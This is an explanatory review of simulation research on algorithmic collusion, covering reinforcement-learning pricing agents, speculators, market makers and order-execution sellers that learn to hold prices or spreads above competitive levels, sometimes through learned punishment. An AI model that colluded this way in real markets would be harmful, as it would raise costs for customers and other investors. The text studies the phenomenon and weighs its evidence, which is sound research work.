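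Banchio and Mantegazza analyse this cycle by letting the learning steps become very small, which turns it into a steady mixture of the two choices. If the traders in the table above explore in 10% of periods and start from suitable, identical estimates, this method gives a mixture in which both favour the wide spread about 85% of the time. With exploration above about 16%, the mixture disappears and both settle on 3 cents. The limit depends on how tempting it is to undercut. In one version of Banchio and Mantegazza's game, each player earns $3.60 if both cooperate and $2.00 if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns $3.80. Cooperation in that game can last until exploration reaches about 67%, far above the 10% or less that is usual in such studies.

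The traders cooperate because they learn about their two options at different speeds. If each could work out after every period what the spread it didn't quote would have earned against the rival's actual quote, and updated both estimates, they would learn to quote 3 cents. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for any game in which every player has one action that is always best. A market maker might be able to make this calculation if it could see its rivals' quotes and estimate how many orders a narrower spread would have won.

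Without that correction, the traders keep choosing an action that would have earned less than another in every period, so the theorem by Nisan and Zerah that guarantees near-competitive prices does not cover them. A weaker, common standard for a good learning algorithm is that a seller does almost as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight. Nisan and Zerah show that two sellers that both meet this standard can still reach arbitrarily high prices when customers have to buy from one of them.

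Banchio and Mantegazza count spontaneous coupling as collusion. This is a looser use of the word, since the coupling involves no punishment. Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, prefers "cooperation" because he mostly studies traders without memory.

### The forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined how algorithms responded when one of them cut its price, because high prices alone do not show whether a threat of retaliation supports them. The algorithms were sellers of goods rather than traders, but most later work builds on this experiment.

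In the main version, two Q-learning sellers chose simultaneously among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Customers shifted gradually towards the cheaper seller. Each seller's choice could depend on both prices from the previous period, which made 225 possible situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by choosing at random and explored less over time. A session ended when neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and sessions typically lasted hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration.

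They measured success by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm at the end, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-period competitive equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is the profit each would earn if they priced as a monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means perfect collusion. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination they tried. In the version they studied most closely it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

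Then they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and let both carry on with the strategies they had learned. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to their original prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and lowered the first algorithm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

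For this market, the formula for permanent punishment gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.4, which happens to be the same as in the market makers' example. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, not much above the 12% that the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory. Both results are consistent with punishment holding prices up. But the algorithms never learned to punish permanently, presumably because any pair that did would have been stuck in a price war after the first random experiment.

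### Was it really punishment?

Later experiments have reproduced the high prices but cast doubt on this explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switched learning off. A forced price cut led to the familiar price war and recovery. A forced price rise had the same effect in 960 of the pairs, consistent with an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more, so the price wars may not be punishment.

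In 914 of the pairs, the sellers returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that recovery after a price cut is therefore no evidence of a rule for dealing with cheats. But a rule that punishes briefly and then forgives would also restore cooperation from every situation, so their result is weaker evidence than it looks. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 92% of sessions. They also noted that after a small forced cut both algorithms cut their prices further, which is easier to explain as punishment than as a simple return to the earlier prices.

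The stronger evidence is about how much a seller could earn by cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut, followed by a return to the old strategy, loses money in 92% of pairs. But they also calculated the best sequence of prices against each rival's fixed strategy, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had both sellers already doing as well as they could. The algorithms missed these opportunities because they explored less as training went on, so they rarely reached the situations where they would have found them.

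Calvano and colleagues had counted about half of their sessions as equilibria, in which neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier test considered only one-step departures from the learned strategy. When they trained sellers for longer, until their strategies were stable as in the original experiment, the available gain fell to 10.4%, but they did this for only five pairs. Learned responses therefore seem to deter the obvious kind of undercutting, while sellers that haven't finished learning fail to find the kinds that would be profitable.

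Cooperation is also specific to the pair that learned it. When Calvano and colleagues matched algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning switched off, the price markup fell by 80% and did not recover. A firm that trains its system privately would therefore not bring working cooperation to the market, but systems that continued learning there could develop it again.

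*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), by the same four economists, addressed a gap in the original experiment by putting Q-learning algorithms in a market like Green and Porter's. The algorithms learned to respond to low prices with temporary price wars, whether a rival or weak demand had caused the low prices. They needed no explicit agreement to do this, though Green and Porter had thought it natural to assume one.

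Learning speed was another limitation, since a shop that changed its prices every few minutes would need years to complete hundreds of thousands of periods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern form of reinforcement learning that can choose any price, not just one from a list, and could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a profitable cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

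Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets because millions of interactions could take place within days or even hours, as Calvano and colleagues point out. They add that their results do not apply directly to these markets, because supply and demand work differently and each firm usually has less power over the price. But even a small effect on prices could be worth a great deal to the traders.

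## What do simulated speculators with private information learn to do?

The pricing algorithms in the previous section could see each other's prices. Speculators in a financial market usually see only a market price, which noise traders also move, and they trade against a market maker that tries to infer what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learning speculators could still earn supra-competitive profits in such a market. The speculators did so in almost every version of the market, but the reason depended on how much noise there was.

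### A market that restarts every period

The experiment extends Kyle's model. In each period a new asset trades once and then expires, much like an option on its last day. Measured in pounds, its value $v$ averages £1, with a standard deviation of £1. Each period has five steps:

1. Two speculators learn $v$ exactly. Each submits an order without seeing the other's.
2. Noise traders submit a random combined order with standard deviation $\sigma_u$.
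3. A market maker, who sees only the total order $y$, sets the price $p$.
4. "Information-insensitive" investors respond to the price but ignore news about $v$. They sell $\xi$ shares for every pound by which the price exceeds £1, and buy $\xi$ shares for every pound by which it falls short. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or retail investors who trade on price charts.
5. The asset pays $v$, and each speculator earns $v - p$ on every share it bought.

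The market maker picks the price that minimises the expected value of

$$(y+z)^2 + \theta\,(p-v)^2$$

where $z$ is the order from the information-insensitive investors. The first term is a cost for being left with a large position, and the second is a cost for mispricing. The market maker doesn't know how the other traders behave, so it estimates what it needs by linear regression on the last 10,000 periods. In the main experiments $\xi$ is 500 and $\theta$ is 0.1. The first term then dominates, and the price is very nearly $1 + y/500$, so each share bought raises it by 0.2p.

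Suppose the asset is worth £2 and the noise traders' order happens to be zero. The possible outcomes include:

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | £1.67 | £55.56 |
| Cartel | 125 | £1.50 | £62.50 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 188 and 125 | £1.63 | £70.31 and £46.88 |

Competing speculators buy more than would maximise their combined profit, because each ignores how its purchases raise the price the other pays. Cooperation here means that both trade less on good information than they would when competing. Cooperation is worthwhile under the earlier formula for permanent punishment if the discount factor is at least 0.53.

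### The learners and the measure

Each speculator keeps a Q-table covering 3,100 situations, one for each combination of last period's price (31 levels), last period's value (10) and the current value (10). Knowing both last period's price and value lets it react when the price moved unusually far for the news. In each situation it chooses among 15 orders, spaced evenly from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.01. Both speculators start by choosing at random, and the chance of a random choice halves about every 14 million periods.

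Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. A session ended only when neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

They measured cooperation by the profit gain $\Delta$ that Calvano and colleagues used, which is 0 under competition and 1 in a perfect cartel. With little noise ($\sigma_u = 0.1$), $\Delta$ was about 0.75. A cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors in this market, so the speculators' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

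A high $\Delta$ is also weak evidence of cooperation by itself. The 15 permitted orders cover little more than the range between the cartel and competition, so two traders who picked from them at random would score about 0.68. The way $\Delta$ responds to changes in the experiment is stronger evidence. When Dou and colleagues removed last period's price from the speculators' situation, $\Delta$ fell to zero. The learners could therefore find the competitive orders on the same list, and did so once they could not react to each other.

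The level of noise has a U-shaped effect. As noise increases, $\Delta$ first falls and then rises again, and other settings also matter differently at the two ends:

| Change | Effect on $\Delta$ with little noise | Effect on $\Delta$ with much noise |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| More speculators, from 2 to 9 | Falls from 4 onwards | Falls |
| Higher discount factor, from 0.05 to 0.95 | Rises | Barely changes |

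The last row suggests that the threat of future punishment supports cooperation only when there is little noise.

### With little noise, a price trigger

After the speculators had finished learning, Dou and colleagues forced one of them to place a larger order for a single period. That speculator earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period, both traded more aggressively and earned less than usual.

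In a second test, the extra order came from the noise traders, so neither speculator had cheated. When it equalled 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, on average the speculators did not respond. When it equalled 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded aggressively in the next period, about equally in all three cases, and somewhat aggressively in the period after. This looks like Green and Porter's price trigger, which an unusual price also sets off, no matter who caused it.

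The paper also plots these responses beside those of perfectly rational speculators using a trigger strategy. The two match closely, partly because Dou and colleagues chose the trigger to reproduce the simulated profit and the size of the strongest response, so the threshold between 0.25% and 2.5% is better evidence.

They describe the learned strategies as approximately a Nash equilibrium, because no small change to a strategy would have raised a speculator's profit, though larger changes might have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that when pricing algorithms deterred a one-period price cut, rivals could still profit from a sequence of cuts. The speculators' strategies could have a similar weakness.

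Dou and colleagues explain how the algorithm can learn a trigger without any model of a rival or a threat. While both speculators are exploring, large orders look best, because they do well against a rival that orders at random. When exploration fades, both therefore place large orders, and the price moves strongly with the news. Large orders now earn less than before, so the speculators' estimates of their value fall in every situation. Where the last price move was moderate, these estimates eventually fall below those for small orders. Both speculators then place small orders, which keeps the next price move moderate and so keeps them placing small orders. After a strong price move, large orders still look best, so the speculators return to them, which has the effect of a punishment.

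The trigger depends on noise being very low. It was the main mechanism when $\sigma_u$ was below about 2.7, which is roughly 1% of the typical size of the speculators' combined order. At $\sigma_u = 20$, or about 7%, most sessions had no trigger. In Kyle's original model, noise traders' orders are typically as large as the informed trader's, so few markets would have prices clear enough for this kind of monitoring.

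### With much noise, a shared learning bias

With $\sigma_u$ at 100, when one speculator was forced to deviate, the other traded as before, even though the deviation had cost it money. Profits were still well above the competitive level, because both speculators had learned to trade too timidly. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

The bias comes from the way Q-learning handles luck. Take the asset worth £2 again, and suppose the other speculator buys 146 shares. An order for 167 shares then earns £62.50 on average and an order for 125 earns £57.29, so the larger order is better. But a typical noise order moves the price by 20p, which changes the profit on the larger order by £33 and on the smaller one by £25. Counting only immediate profit, learning might go like this:

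1. The speculator's estimates for both orders are accurate, so it places the larger one.
2. By chance, the noise traders buy at the same time as the speculator in several periods close together. They push up the price it pays, and its estimate for the larger order falls to £56.
3. The smaller order now looks better, so the speculator switches. It tries the larger order again only when exploring, which happens less and less often, so the estimate stays at £56.

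If the noise traders had sold instead, the estimate for the larger order might have risen to £69. The speculator would have kept placing that order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back to about £62.50. After bad luck, however, the estimate can stay too low permanently because the speculator stops placing the order. This happens less often with the smaller order because its profits vary less. Over millions of periods, the speculator therefore discards more large orders than small ones, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

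If only one speculator traded timidly, it would give up profit, but when both do, each gains more from the other's restraint than it loses from its own.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, profits in noisy markets rose when the speculators had a higher learning rate. This fits the explanation, since a higher learning rate gives more weight to recent luck. With $\sigma_u$ at 250, each speculator earned about 54.5 per period, compared with about 48.9 under competition and 55.0 under a cartel. That puts $\Delta$ at roughly 0.9, well above the score for random choices, so the speculators must have been favouring small orders.

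In workshop slides that discuss the paper and share its title, Yang (2025) says other simulations have found similar caution. In Yang's own simulation, Q-learning speculators were less likely to attack a currency and so avoided setting off a crisis. This bias could therefore make a currency market more stable, even though it costs other investors money in a different market.

Dou and colleagues call both mechanisms "AI collusion", because in both cases profits exceed the competitive level and a speculator could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively. Only the price trigger is tacit collusion in the strict sense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" for traders that have made no agreement and have no intent.

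### What happens to prices, and who pays

When two speculators compete, the price moves by two-thirds of the difference between the asset's true value and £1. When they form a cartel, it moves by half that difference. At a $\Delta$ of 0.75, if both always traded with the same restraint, it would move by about 58%, leaving a pricing error a quarter larger than under competition. Price informativeness, which Dou and colleagues measure by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders, would be about 23% lower than under competition.

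In the 2024 version, Dou and colleagues pointed out a paradox in cooperation that relies on a price trigger. Speculators can monitor each other only if prices are informative, but cooperating makes prices less informative.

The paper also reports lower liquidity, but it defines liquidity unusually, as how little the market maker's position changes when a noise trader places an order. With little noise, a full cartel halves liquidity in this sense. The market maker would notice the change, but a customer hardly would, because the price impact of an order stays at almost exactly 0.2p per share. That impact is determined by the information-insensitive investors' demand.

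The speculators' profits come from the other investors, and the market maker roughly breaks even. With $\xi$ at 500, the average gains and losses per period were:

| Noise ($\sigma_u$) | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

In the noisiest market, the noise traders push the price so far from £1 that the information-insensitive investors make money by trading against them.

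Most of these losses would also occur under competition. With little noise, the information-insensitive investors would still lose about 98 per period to two competing speculators, so cooperation costs them about 10 more. Noise traders lose almost the same amount either way, because their losses depend on price impact, which hardly changes. The information-insensitive investors therefore bear almost the whole cost of cooperation in all three markets, including the noisiest, where cooperation reduces their gains.

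### How much depends on the set-up?

The market maker's behaviour is the most artificial part of the model. In the main experiments it gives much more weight to its own position than to accurate prices, while Kyle's market maker considers only accuracy. Dou and colleagues prove that a price trigger cannot support cooperation when $\xi$ is small relative to $\theta$, because prices are then close to Kyle's. In experiments with $\xi$ at 5, they found only the learning bias.

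Those experiments don't really test Kyle's case, however. Even with $\xi$ at 5, the market maker's pricing formula puts only 0.4% of the weight on its own estimate of the asset's value. A market with $\xi$ at 5 and $\sigma_u$ at 0.1 is practically the original market with $\sigma_u$ at 10 and every order reduced to a hundredth of its size, so Dou and colleagues had in effect increased the noise rather than made pricing more accurate.

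Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, fill this gap with Q-learning speculators in a plain Kyle market, without information-insensitive investors. On a measure based on order size instead of profit, their speculators ended up 86% of the way from competition to the cartel. When Tran and Yu forced one speculator to cheat, the other never reacted, and the cheat's profit rose by 23% of one period's competitive profit. Speculators that cared only about the current period traded even less than a cartel would, although later punishment could not deter them. With a tenth of the noise, the other speculator reacted weakly to cheating, but cheating was still profitable. These results support the learning-bias account. They provide little evidence about the price trigger, because Tran and Yu's market lacks the investors that Dou and colleagues believe the trigger needs.

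Tran and Yu also found that the bias disappears if the speculators also update their estimates for orders they didn't place, the same correction that ends spontaneous coupling. A trader could calculate these updates if it knew its own price impact. Dou and colleagues reply that such methods need an accurate model of the market and can go wrong if the model is mistaken. Their objection is fair, but trading firms put a lot of effort into estimating price impact, and even a rough estimate might remove much of the bias.

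The results also held under several changes to the design, including different learning rates, different exploration schedules, and a market maker that itself used Q-learning. Giving the speculators a longer history of prices made the price trigger more effective. Dou and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning for future work.

Yang doubts that anyone would train a trading system for so long, or have enough data to do it, especially as market conditions keep changing. At one period a second, the sessions would have lasted between eight months and about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds already train such systems in simulated markets, where many periods can be run quickly. Faster learning methods might also shorten training. At the same pace, the deep reinforcement learning that Frick tested on pricing would take about 14 hours, though Frick's test included no noise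 traders.

If firms trained their systems in separate simulators, a price trigger would probably fail in the real market, as the pricing algorithms' cooperation mostly failed with new partners. The learning bias should carry over more easily, because a system that learned to trade timidly in a noisy simulator would probably do the same in the real market, whoever else was trading there.

In slides for the ECB, Goldstein defends simulation as the best method available because these systems are too complex for theory and there is little real data. Goldstein also argues that experiments on algorithms should transfer to real markets better than experiments on people. Such transfer depends on firms using algorithms like those in the experiment, and the Bank of England found little sign in 2025 that networks trading on their own were widely used.

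Both speculators in the main experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues wrote in the March 2025 version that this similarity helps cooperation but is not necessary for it. When algorithms set prices, mixing different kinds of learner can prevent cooperation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two language-model agents settled into high prices after 195 rounds on average, whereas a language-model agent paired with a Q-learner did not do so within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. A thousand rounds is very little time for a Q-learner that is still adapting, but the result was the same when the Q-learner had finished training and no longer changed.

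Cooperation that arises from learning bias could break down if one firm built a better learner and took advantage of its timid rivals. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding a second layer of learning in which each speculator chose its own learning rate. The speculators often settled on cruder learning than was available, even though each would have earned more by improving alone. The proposed explanation is that when one improves, the others do too, until nobody earns much. It is hard to believe that real firms would hold back for this reason, because people choose their algorithms and can keep an improvement secret for as long as it makes money.

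## Do learning market makers and order-execution systems cooperate too?

Simulated market makers and order-execution systems have also done better than they should under competition. An execution system gradually buys or sells a large holding, usually for a big investor such as a pension fund. Learning market makers end up with wide spreads, mostly because noise in their profits hides the benefit of undercutting. Learning sellers end up selling slowly, and in the most recent experiment a seller sped up when its rival broke the pattern.

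### Market makers that cannot tell whether undercutting pays

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, tested Q-learning market makers in a market like Glosten and Milgrom's. A client wants to buy one share, and two market makers each quote a price without knowing what the share is worth. The client values the share at its true value plus a random personal amount, and buys at the lower quote if that quote is below the client's valuation. Clients therefore buy more often when the share is worth more. The share then pays off, the market makers update their estimates, and a new client arrives. Each run had a million clients, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

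The market makers kept no record of earlier quotes, so neither could punish the other. They learned to charge more when clients were better informed, as theory predicts. But they usually settled on the same price, which was above the competitive one.

This happens because noise in profits hides the gain from undercutting. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £9.90 or £10.10, and both market makers quote 1p above the competitive price. They split each order, so each earns 0.5p per sale on average. A quote 0.1p lower would win the whole order and earn 0.9p. But the profit on a single sale has a standard deviation of 10p, because it depends on what the share turns out to be worth. A market maker would need about 2,500 sales at the lower price to measure its average profit to within 0.2p, half the 0.4p gain. If both were quoting 4p above the competitive price, the gain would be 1.9p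 and about 110 sales would be enough. Prices therefore fall early in training and stop falling once the market makers explore too rarely to detect the remaining gain.

This also explains why better-informed clients make the market makers more competitive, which is the most surprising result. Suppose clients buy four times as often when the share is worth £10.10 as when it is worth £9.90. When a client buys, the share is then probably worth £10.10, so its value is less uncertain. The standard deviation of profit falls from 10p to 8p, and 1,600 sales are enough instead of 2,500. Clients still pay a higher price, because the competitive price rises from £10.00 to £10.06, but the markup on top of it shrinks. To isolate this effect, Colliard and colleagues compared informed clients with others who were just as likely to buy at any given price, but whose valuations were unrelated to the share's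 value.

Adding market makers also reduced the markup. In theory two are enough for full competition, but for learners a third or fourth rival makes undercutting more rewarding, because each market maker's share of a tied order is smaller. With five market makers in the example, the gain from undercutting rises from 0.4p to 0.7p, and learners need about 820 sales to detect it. Learning errors can also hurt the market maker. An early abstract by Colliard reports that a market maker with no rivals charged less than the standard monopoly price.

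The trained market makers raised their prices when volatility rose but did not lower them when it fell. When Colliard and colleagues made the share more volatile, the market makers lost more to informed clients, and their estimate of the profit from the usual price fell until a higher price looked better. When the researchers made the share less volatile, the usual price became more profitable, so the market makers had no reason to change it. Spreads could therefore stay wider after a burst of volatility had passed.

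### Does a smaller price step help?

Exchanges set a tick, the smallest amount by which prices can differ. If two market makers tie at a markup of $m$ and the tick is $t$, each earns $m/2$ per order, and one that undercuts by one tick earns $m - t$. Undercutting gains nothing when $m$ is $2t$ or less. Rational market makers can therefore sustain a 2p markup with a tick of 1p, but only a 0.2p markup with a tick of 0.1p, without any threats or learning errors.

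*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) found that a large tick obstructs competition between learning market makers. A smaller tick lowered customers' trading costs, but the algorithms took longer to settle. Cartea and colleagues call the high-cost outcomes tacit collusion. This is the looser use of the term, because they also prove that in symmetric two-player games many learning algorithms settle at equilibria of the single-period game, where no punishment is needed to hold traders in place.

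Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick can even widen spreads. In the earlier example, cutting the tick from 0.1p to 0.01p raises the gain from undercutting from 0.4p to 0.49p, so market makers need about 1,670 sales to detect it instead of 2,500. But they also have ten times as many prices to explore, so each price gets about a tenth as many trials. The two findings are compatible because slow learning causes only a delay if the market makers keep exploring, but a lasting markup if they stop exploring before they have learned.

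### Wide spreads without memory

Han studied market makers that choose spreads at random, with better odds for spreads that have earned more. A setting called the temperature controls how much past earnings affect the odds. At a high temperature all spreads have almost equal odds, and at a low one the market makers nearly always choose the spread that has earned the most. In one experiment two market makers chose among ten spreads from 0.1 to 1.0, and the only equilibrium was for both to quote 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, they quoted a spread of 0.3 most often, 17% of the time, and a spread of 0.1 only 9% of the time.

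This is weak evidence of cooperation. Customers trade at the better of the two quotes, which would average about 0.32 with these frequencies. It would average 0.39 if both market makers picked spreads completely at random, so much of the excess over 0.1 may be due to randomness. In a similar market with four spreads on each side, lowering the temperature to 0.01 made the market makers choose the lowest pair more than 99% of the time.

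Starting estimates also affected the outcome. In a version with only two spreads, undercutting the wide one raised a market maker's profit from 0.40 to 0.41, a smaller gain than most real ones from undercutting. Eight out of ten runs ended at the narrow spread when all estimates started at zero, but eight out of ten ended at the wide spread when it started with an advantage of 0.02.

Han also proves that even an unlimited number of market makers need not all quote the lowest spread. If the temperature falls too slowly as their number grows, each ends up choosing at random, because its share of any order is almost nothing. He concludes that adding market makers is not an effective remedy. But customers need only one good quote, and with ten possible spreads and 20 market makers choosing at random, at least one quotes the lowest spread 88% of the time.

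*Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) uses deep reinforcement learning instead of Q-tables. In its model, clients ask several dealers for quotes, and a dealer's chance of winning the order falls smoothly as its quote gets worse. Dealers must also limit how much of the asset they hold. Cont and Xiong calculated the spreads that competing dealers would quote in equilibrium and those that would maximise joint profit. The learning dealers shared no information, yet their spreads ended up clearly above the equilibrium, so switching to neural networks does not by itself restore competition. Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion because of the size of the spreads, although a dealer in their model has no direct way of punishing a rival, since its quotes depend only on its own holdings.

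### A learning rule that finds the competitive spread

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, reach the opposite result with a different kind of learner. In their model two or more market makers quote prices to a trader who knows what the asset is worth and has to trade. The trader buys if the value is above the midpoint of the best quotes and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, market makers break even on each side:

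$$\text{ask} = E[V \mid V > m], \qquad \text{bid} = E[V \mid V < m]$$

Here $V$ is the value, $m$ is the midpoint, and the ask and bid are the best prices at which the trader can buy and sell. If every value between £9.90 and £10.10 is equally likely, the midpoint is £10.00, the ask is £10.05 and the bid is £9.95. Doubling the range of values doubles the spread from 10p to 20p, but the market makers still earn nothing, so a spread that widens in a volatile market is not a sign of cooperation.

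Their market makers use "no-internal-regret" learning. In the long run, such a learner could not have noticeably raised its average profit by replacing one quote with another every time it was used. This rules out two market makers repeatedly tying at a wide spread, because each would have earned nearly twice as much by quoting a slightly narrower one. Onger and Foscari prove that, under a condition on the distribution of values, the learners' average behaviour approaches the competitive quotes as the tick shrinks towards zero.

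The strictness of the rule matters because the weaker hindsight standard that Nisan and Zerah examined allows high prices when customers have to buy, and Onger and Foscari's trader has to trade. The guarantee also requires every market maker to use a rule this strict, and a Q-learner that stops exploring doesn't use one.

### Selling a large holding

A fund that sells a large holding all at once gets a poor price. The standard model of the problem, by Almgren and Chriss, separates two effects. In each period $t$, the price received and the next market price are

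$$\tilde S_t = S_{t-1} - a V_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} - \kappa V_t + \text{noise}$$

where $V_t$ is the number of shares sold in that period. The temporary effect $a$ disappears afterwards, while the permanent effect $\kappa$ lowers every later price. Suppose a fund has 100 shares priced at $10 and ten periods to sell them, with $a = 0.002$ and $\kappa = 0.001$. Selling everything immediately brings in $20 less than the $1,000 the holding was worth. Selling ten shares a period costs only $6.50, and no other schedule does better on average.

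A second fund selling the same asset changes this. Each fund's sales lower the prices that the other receives, so each wants to sell before the other does. If both must sell 100 shares, and one option is to sell 15 a period in the first half and 5 a period in the second, each fund's cost is:

| Own schedule | Rival sells evenly | Rival sells early |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | $13.00 | $14.25 |
| Early | $12.13 | $13.75 |

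Each seller has lower costs if it sells early, whatever the other does. But both would have lower costs if they cooperated and sold evenly over time than if both sold early. Buyers pay more when the sellers cooperate because the price falls more slowly, though it ends up equally low either way.

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Lillo and Macrì trained pairs of deep Q-learning sellers on this task. Each seller knew the time, the latest price and its own remaining shares. They ran 20 pairs at each of three noise levels, with 5,000 training rounds and 2,500 test rounds per pair. With almost no noise, most pairs had average costs between the equilibrium and the joint optimum. With more noise, only about half did. In many of the other pairs, one seller sold quickly and had lower costs than in equilibrium, while the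 slower seller had higher costs.

The design may have helped the sellers learn to sell evenly, because the amounts they tried when exploring were centred on the even schedule, which is the cooperative one. But the sellers also drifted towards even selling when Lillo and Macrì centred exploration on the equilibrium schedule, which partly answers this concern. Lillo and Macrì declined to call the result tacit collusion because they had not tested for punishment.

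### Testing sellers for punishment

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, removed these possible sources of bias. Their sellers explored all permitted amounts equally and traded simultaneously, whereas Lillo and Macrì's took turns in random order. Ten pairs that saw only the current situation stayed close to the equilibrium. The price had almost no effect on their networks' output, but rebuilding the networks to give it more influence made little difference. When the sellers could also use the history of prices and their own trades since the start of the sale, both sellers in many pairs had lower costs than in equilibrium. Training for up to 60,000 sales did not bring them fully to the joint optimum.

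Many different histories can lead to the same price, so a seller can infer little from the latest price alone about how fast its rival has been selling. The training reward also included an extra penalty for large trades, which by itself favours slower selling. Comparing sellers with and without memory therefore gives better evidence of cooperation than measuring how far either group is from the equilibrium.

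In October the same two researchers tested for punishment directly. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten new pairs of sellers with memory, using a different deep-learning method and no extra charge. Both sellers in every pair paid less than in equilibrium. The test then had three steps:

1. They trained a fresh seller against a rival that followed the average learned schedule and could not react. The fresh seller found a cheaper schedule, so there was something to gain by breaking the pattern.
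2. They returned to the original pairs, switched learning off, and forced one seller to make the first trade of that cheaper schedule. After that it followed its own learned strategy again.
3. They compared its costs when the other seller reacted with its costs when the other kept to its usual schedule.

The other seller sold more than usual in periods two to five. This reaction cost the deviator more than it had gained by deviating, in every pair and whichever seller deviated. It did not noticeably change the reacting seller's own costs. The reaction also doesn't look like simple self-interest, because nearby schedules would have saved the reacting seller more money while hurting its rival less.

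This is the best evidence so far of learned punishment in an execution task, but it is narrow. Koulouris and Campajola count 10,000 test cases. But random price moves were practically absent, so the 500 repetitions for each pair and role were nearly identical, and the evidence amounts to about 20 cases. The reactions were also tiny, less than about a tenth of a share per period. In Lillo and Macrì's moderate-noise market, ordinary price moves are several times larger than the effect of a tenth of a share, so sellers there would struggle to detect such reactions.

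The study also tested only one deviation. Nobody has checked whether a longer sequence of deviations can beat these sellers, as it can the pricing algorithms, or whether they also react to a rival that sells too slowly. During training, the tested kind of deviation became more common until about the 18,000th sale and then rarer, as one would expect if punishment had begun to deter it. But the sellers also explored less and less until the 30,000th sale, which would make any deviation rarer.

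### What raises or lowers cooperation

The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise ranking, but they allow a rough comparison.

| Feature | Learning market makers | Learning sellers |
|---|---|---|
| More traders | Smaller markup (Colliard and colleagues), though individual quotes may stay wide (Han) | Only pairs tested |
| Memory | Raises profits, but wide spreads occur without it | Made low costs far more common when sellers traded simultaneously |
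| Smaller price step | Lower costs but slower learning (Cartea and colleagues), sometimes wider spreads (Colliard and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Better-informed customers | Wider spread but smaller markup | Not tested |
| Noisier results | Larger markup | Fewer pairs in which both sellers gain |
| Learning rule | Competitive with no-internal-regret learning, not with Q-learning | Two deep-learning methods gave similar results |

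The studies differ most on the role of memory. In Han's market, far-sighted market makers earned 0.112 per period if they remembered the last quotes and 0.093 if they did not, but several kinds of market maker kept wide spreads without memory. Koulouris and Campajola's sellers, however, needed memory to avoid competing. Noise could account for much of the difference. Colliard and colleagues' market makers received such erratic profits that they failed to discover the benefit of undercutting, an error that doesn't require memory. Koulouris and Campajola's sellers faced almost no noise, so they could learn how profitable competing was, and only a strategy that reacted to the rival's behaviour kept them from competing. Dou and colleagues' speculators showed the same division between low-noise and high-noise markets.

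If this explanation is right, a noisier market should weaken the sellers' punishment and might replace it with a shared learning error. Lillo and Macrì's sellers had no memory of past prices and still often did better than the equilibrium in noisy markets. This fits the explanation, but their exploration rule could have produced the same result. An experiment that varied both noise and memory, with a neutral exploration rule, would separate the two explanations.

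## Is it really cooperation, and has it been seen outside simulations?

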